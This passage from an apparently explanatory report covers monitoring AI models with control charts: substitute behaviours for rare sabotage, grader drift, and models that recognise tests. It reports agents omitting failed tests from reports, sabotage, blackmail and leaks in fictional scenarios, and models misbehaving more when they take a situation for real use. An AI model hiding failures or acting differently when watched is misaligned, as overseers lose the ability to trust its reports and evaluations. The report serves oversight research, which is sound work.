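A user who cannot afford enough tasks to track sabotage, which is rare, can track a milder and more common behaviour, such as leaving a failed test out of a report. Suppose the agent does this in 5% of tasks, and an update multiplies the odds of both behaviours by five. Sabotage then rises from 0.1% to 0.5% of tasks, and omissions rise from 5% to 21%. An alarm set at nine or more omissions in 60 tasks would detect this change 90% of the time, with a 0.3% false-alarm rate. The 2,350-task check for sabotage has the same rates, but the 60 tasks cost about $216.

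This works only if the two behaviours vary together, and the evidence is mixed. In Wang and colleagues' agent-safety study, models that carried out fewer harmful tasks in AgentHarm also tended to resist jailbreaks. The rank correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge, with a wide 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97. The correlation is unsurprising because both benchmarks measure compliance with harmful requests.

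Less similar behaviours predicted each other poorly. Skill at judging whether recorded agent behaviour was unsafe correlated at 0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios from Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment study (2025). With more models, the correlation fell to 0.23. Small samples can also produce strong correlations by chance. With seven models, correctly recognising harmless behaviour seemed to go with carrying out more harmful tasks (correlation −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

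These correlations also come from comparisons between different models, whereas monitoring depends on whether two behaviours change together when one model changes. Kaplan's experiments are closer to this, since harmful medical training weakened both Qwen's refusals and its answers about resources and influence. However, they cover only one kind of change in a small model. A substitute should therefore resemble the rare behaviour as closely as possible, and even if it stays steady, that is weak evidence that the rare behaviour has stayed the same.

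Another approach is to make the behaviour more likely. Anthropic tested new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were their own. This produces more cases to count, but the resulting rate is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

The table gives a verdict on each behaviour. The SDs assume independent responses, and variation in serving conditions would add to them.

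| Behaviour | Public benchmark | Typical rate | SD with 200 responses | Can a user chart it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | StrongREJECT, as Jordan ran it in 2026 | 81–98% | 1.0–2.8 points | Yes, to catch a lost safeguard |
| Refusing harmless requests | FalseReject (2025) | 15–45% | 2.5–3.5 points | Yes, the best candidate |
| Sycophancy | SyPS (2026) | 9% of guidance chats, 18% with pushback | 2.0–2.7 points | Yes, with a fixed grader |
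| Honesty | MASK (2025) | Depends on the pressure in the prompt | Up to 3.5 points | Probably, with paired prompts |
| Calibrated confidence | Any questions with known answers | Depends on the questions | About 3 points | Yes, without a grader |
| Political even-handedness | Polistemics (2026) | Gaps of 5–12 points between parties | 3.1 points for 100 pairs at a 95% pass rate | Yes, as a fixed difference |
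| Resisting injected instructions | WASP (2025) | 31–94% on InjecAgent | 1.7–3.5 points | Yes, for known attacks |
| Deception or sabotage by agents | Agentic Misalignment (2025) | Perhaps 0.1% in ordinary tasks | 0.2 points, twice the rate itself | Only through substitutes |

### The grader is a second instrument

Changing the grader can shift the scores on a chart substantially. In Li's tests, replacing the grader raised average scores on most criteria, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a stricter prompt lowered helpfulness scores by 0.15. In an audit of medical note-writing software cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, a new instruction to the grader raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

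The best protection is to run an open-weight grader on one's own computers, with the weights, prompt, software and settings fixed, so that no provider can change it. The grader should also have its own controls, like the human-scored answers in Li's method. The user can add the checks that *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) applied to eight grader models, such as swapping the order of two answers to see whether the verdict changes.

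Archived responses help show whether a change came from the grader or the model. If the refusal rate rises from 30% to 36%, the helpline company can have the grader rescore 200 responses from the baseline period. The text of these responses is unchanged, so if the grader now marks about 36% of them as refusals, the grader has changed. If it still marks 30%, the model or its serving system has probably changed. The company can also use the archive to recalculate its baseline whenever it replaces the grader.

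Rescoring is precise because only the grader's inconsistency adds noise. In *The Instability of Safety*, a Claude grader at its default temperature labelled the two responses differently in 0.4% of identical pairs from one model and 3.6% from another. At 3.6%, about seven of 200 labels would change, some in each direction, giving the refusal rate an SD of 1.3 points. A grader change that moved the rate by 6 points would therefore be easy to detect.

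A frozen grader can still become unreliable if the model it grades changes its style. For instance, a grader that learned to recognise blunt refusals may miss polite ones, yet still score perfectly on the old controls. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend that people also review fresh cases, and propose using a CUSUM chart to track how often the reviewers disagree with the grader. The fresh sample should include responses that the grader passed, because these will include any failures it did not recognise.

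### Models that recognise a test

Many models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of evaluations from 333 records of real use. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. In each family of closed models, the newest model performed best.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* cites an experiment in which only five of 25 models had a gap in compliance above 1%, and another in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much the same as usual. However, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its remarks about being tested. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave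 in scenarios designed to tempt it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would not be reliable.

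For a control chart, a constant effect would do limited harm, because it would be part of the baseline. The danger is that an update changes how often the model recognises the controls. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases, but in only 1% of cases that it takes for tests, and that it recognises half of the control prompts. The chart's average is then

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%.

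If an update raises recognition to 90%, the average falls to 1.9%, although nothing has improved for users. If the same update also quadruples misbehaviour in real use, to 40%, the average is 4.9%, which still appears on the chart as a slight improvement.

To look for signs that the model recognises control prompts as tests, a user can ask it in a separate session whether each prompt comes from a test, and chart the share of yes answers. Prompts that the model usually takes for real use make better controls. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model about a prompt does not reveal whether it recognised the test while answering. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

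Replaying real conversations is a more direct remedy. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that models may recognise handwritten prompts as tests, and suggest studying real conversations as well. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* has a new model respond to conversations taken from a live service, and uses its rate of misbehaviour to predict the rate after release. This method avoids most of the cues that give tests away, and it generally outperformed traditional evaluations.

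A customer can do the same with its stored conversations. This is much harder with agents that rely heavily on tools, because the files and websites they use have to respond as they did the first time. Sabotage is therefore also difficult to measure this way.

### A steady chart of a misaligned model

A control chart compares a model only with its own past, so it can miss bad behaviour that was present from the start. If an agent hides failed tests in 5% of its reports from the first day, the baseline is 5% and later runs at that rate will fall within the limits. Qwen refused only 62% of harmful requests after Kaplan trained it entirely on harmful medical answers. If a provider had released that version first, its refusal chart could have been as steady as a safe model's.

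Garcia-Lorite and Merino likewise note that their measure of distance between sets of responses shows how much behaviour has changed, but not whether the change is desirable. Their method can also compare responses with an expected set that people define in advance. The equivalent on a control chart is a second line at the highest acceptable rate, which the company should set before it sees the baseline. If it can accept hidden failures in at most 2% of reports, it needs to check about 150 reports and find no hidden failures to be 95% confident that the model meets the standard.

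Control prompts can reveal changes only in the situations they include. A model that sabotages work only when it has access to a company's payment system would pass every control that does not include that access. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that companies' usual measures of live products also leave gaps. Clicks, speed and completed tasks show whether a product serves the company's goals, but not whether it helps users check the model's answers. To find out, a company has to measure this separately, for example by having people review whether the answers give sources that users could check.
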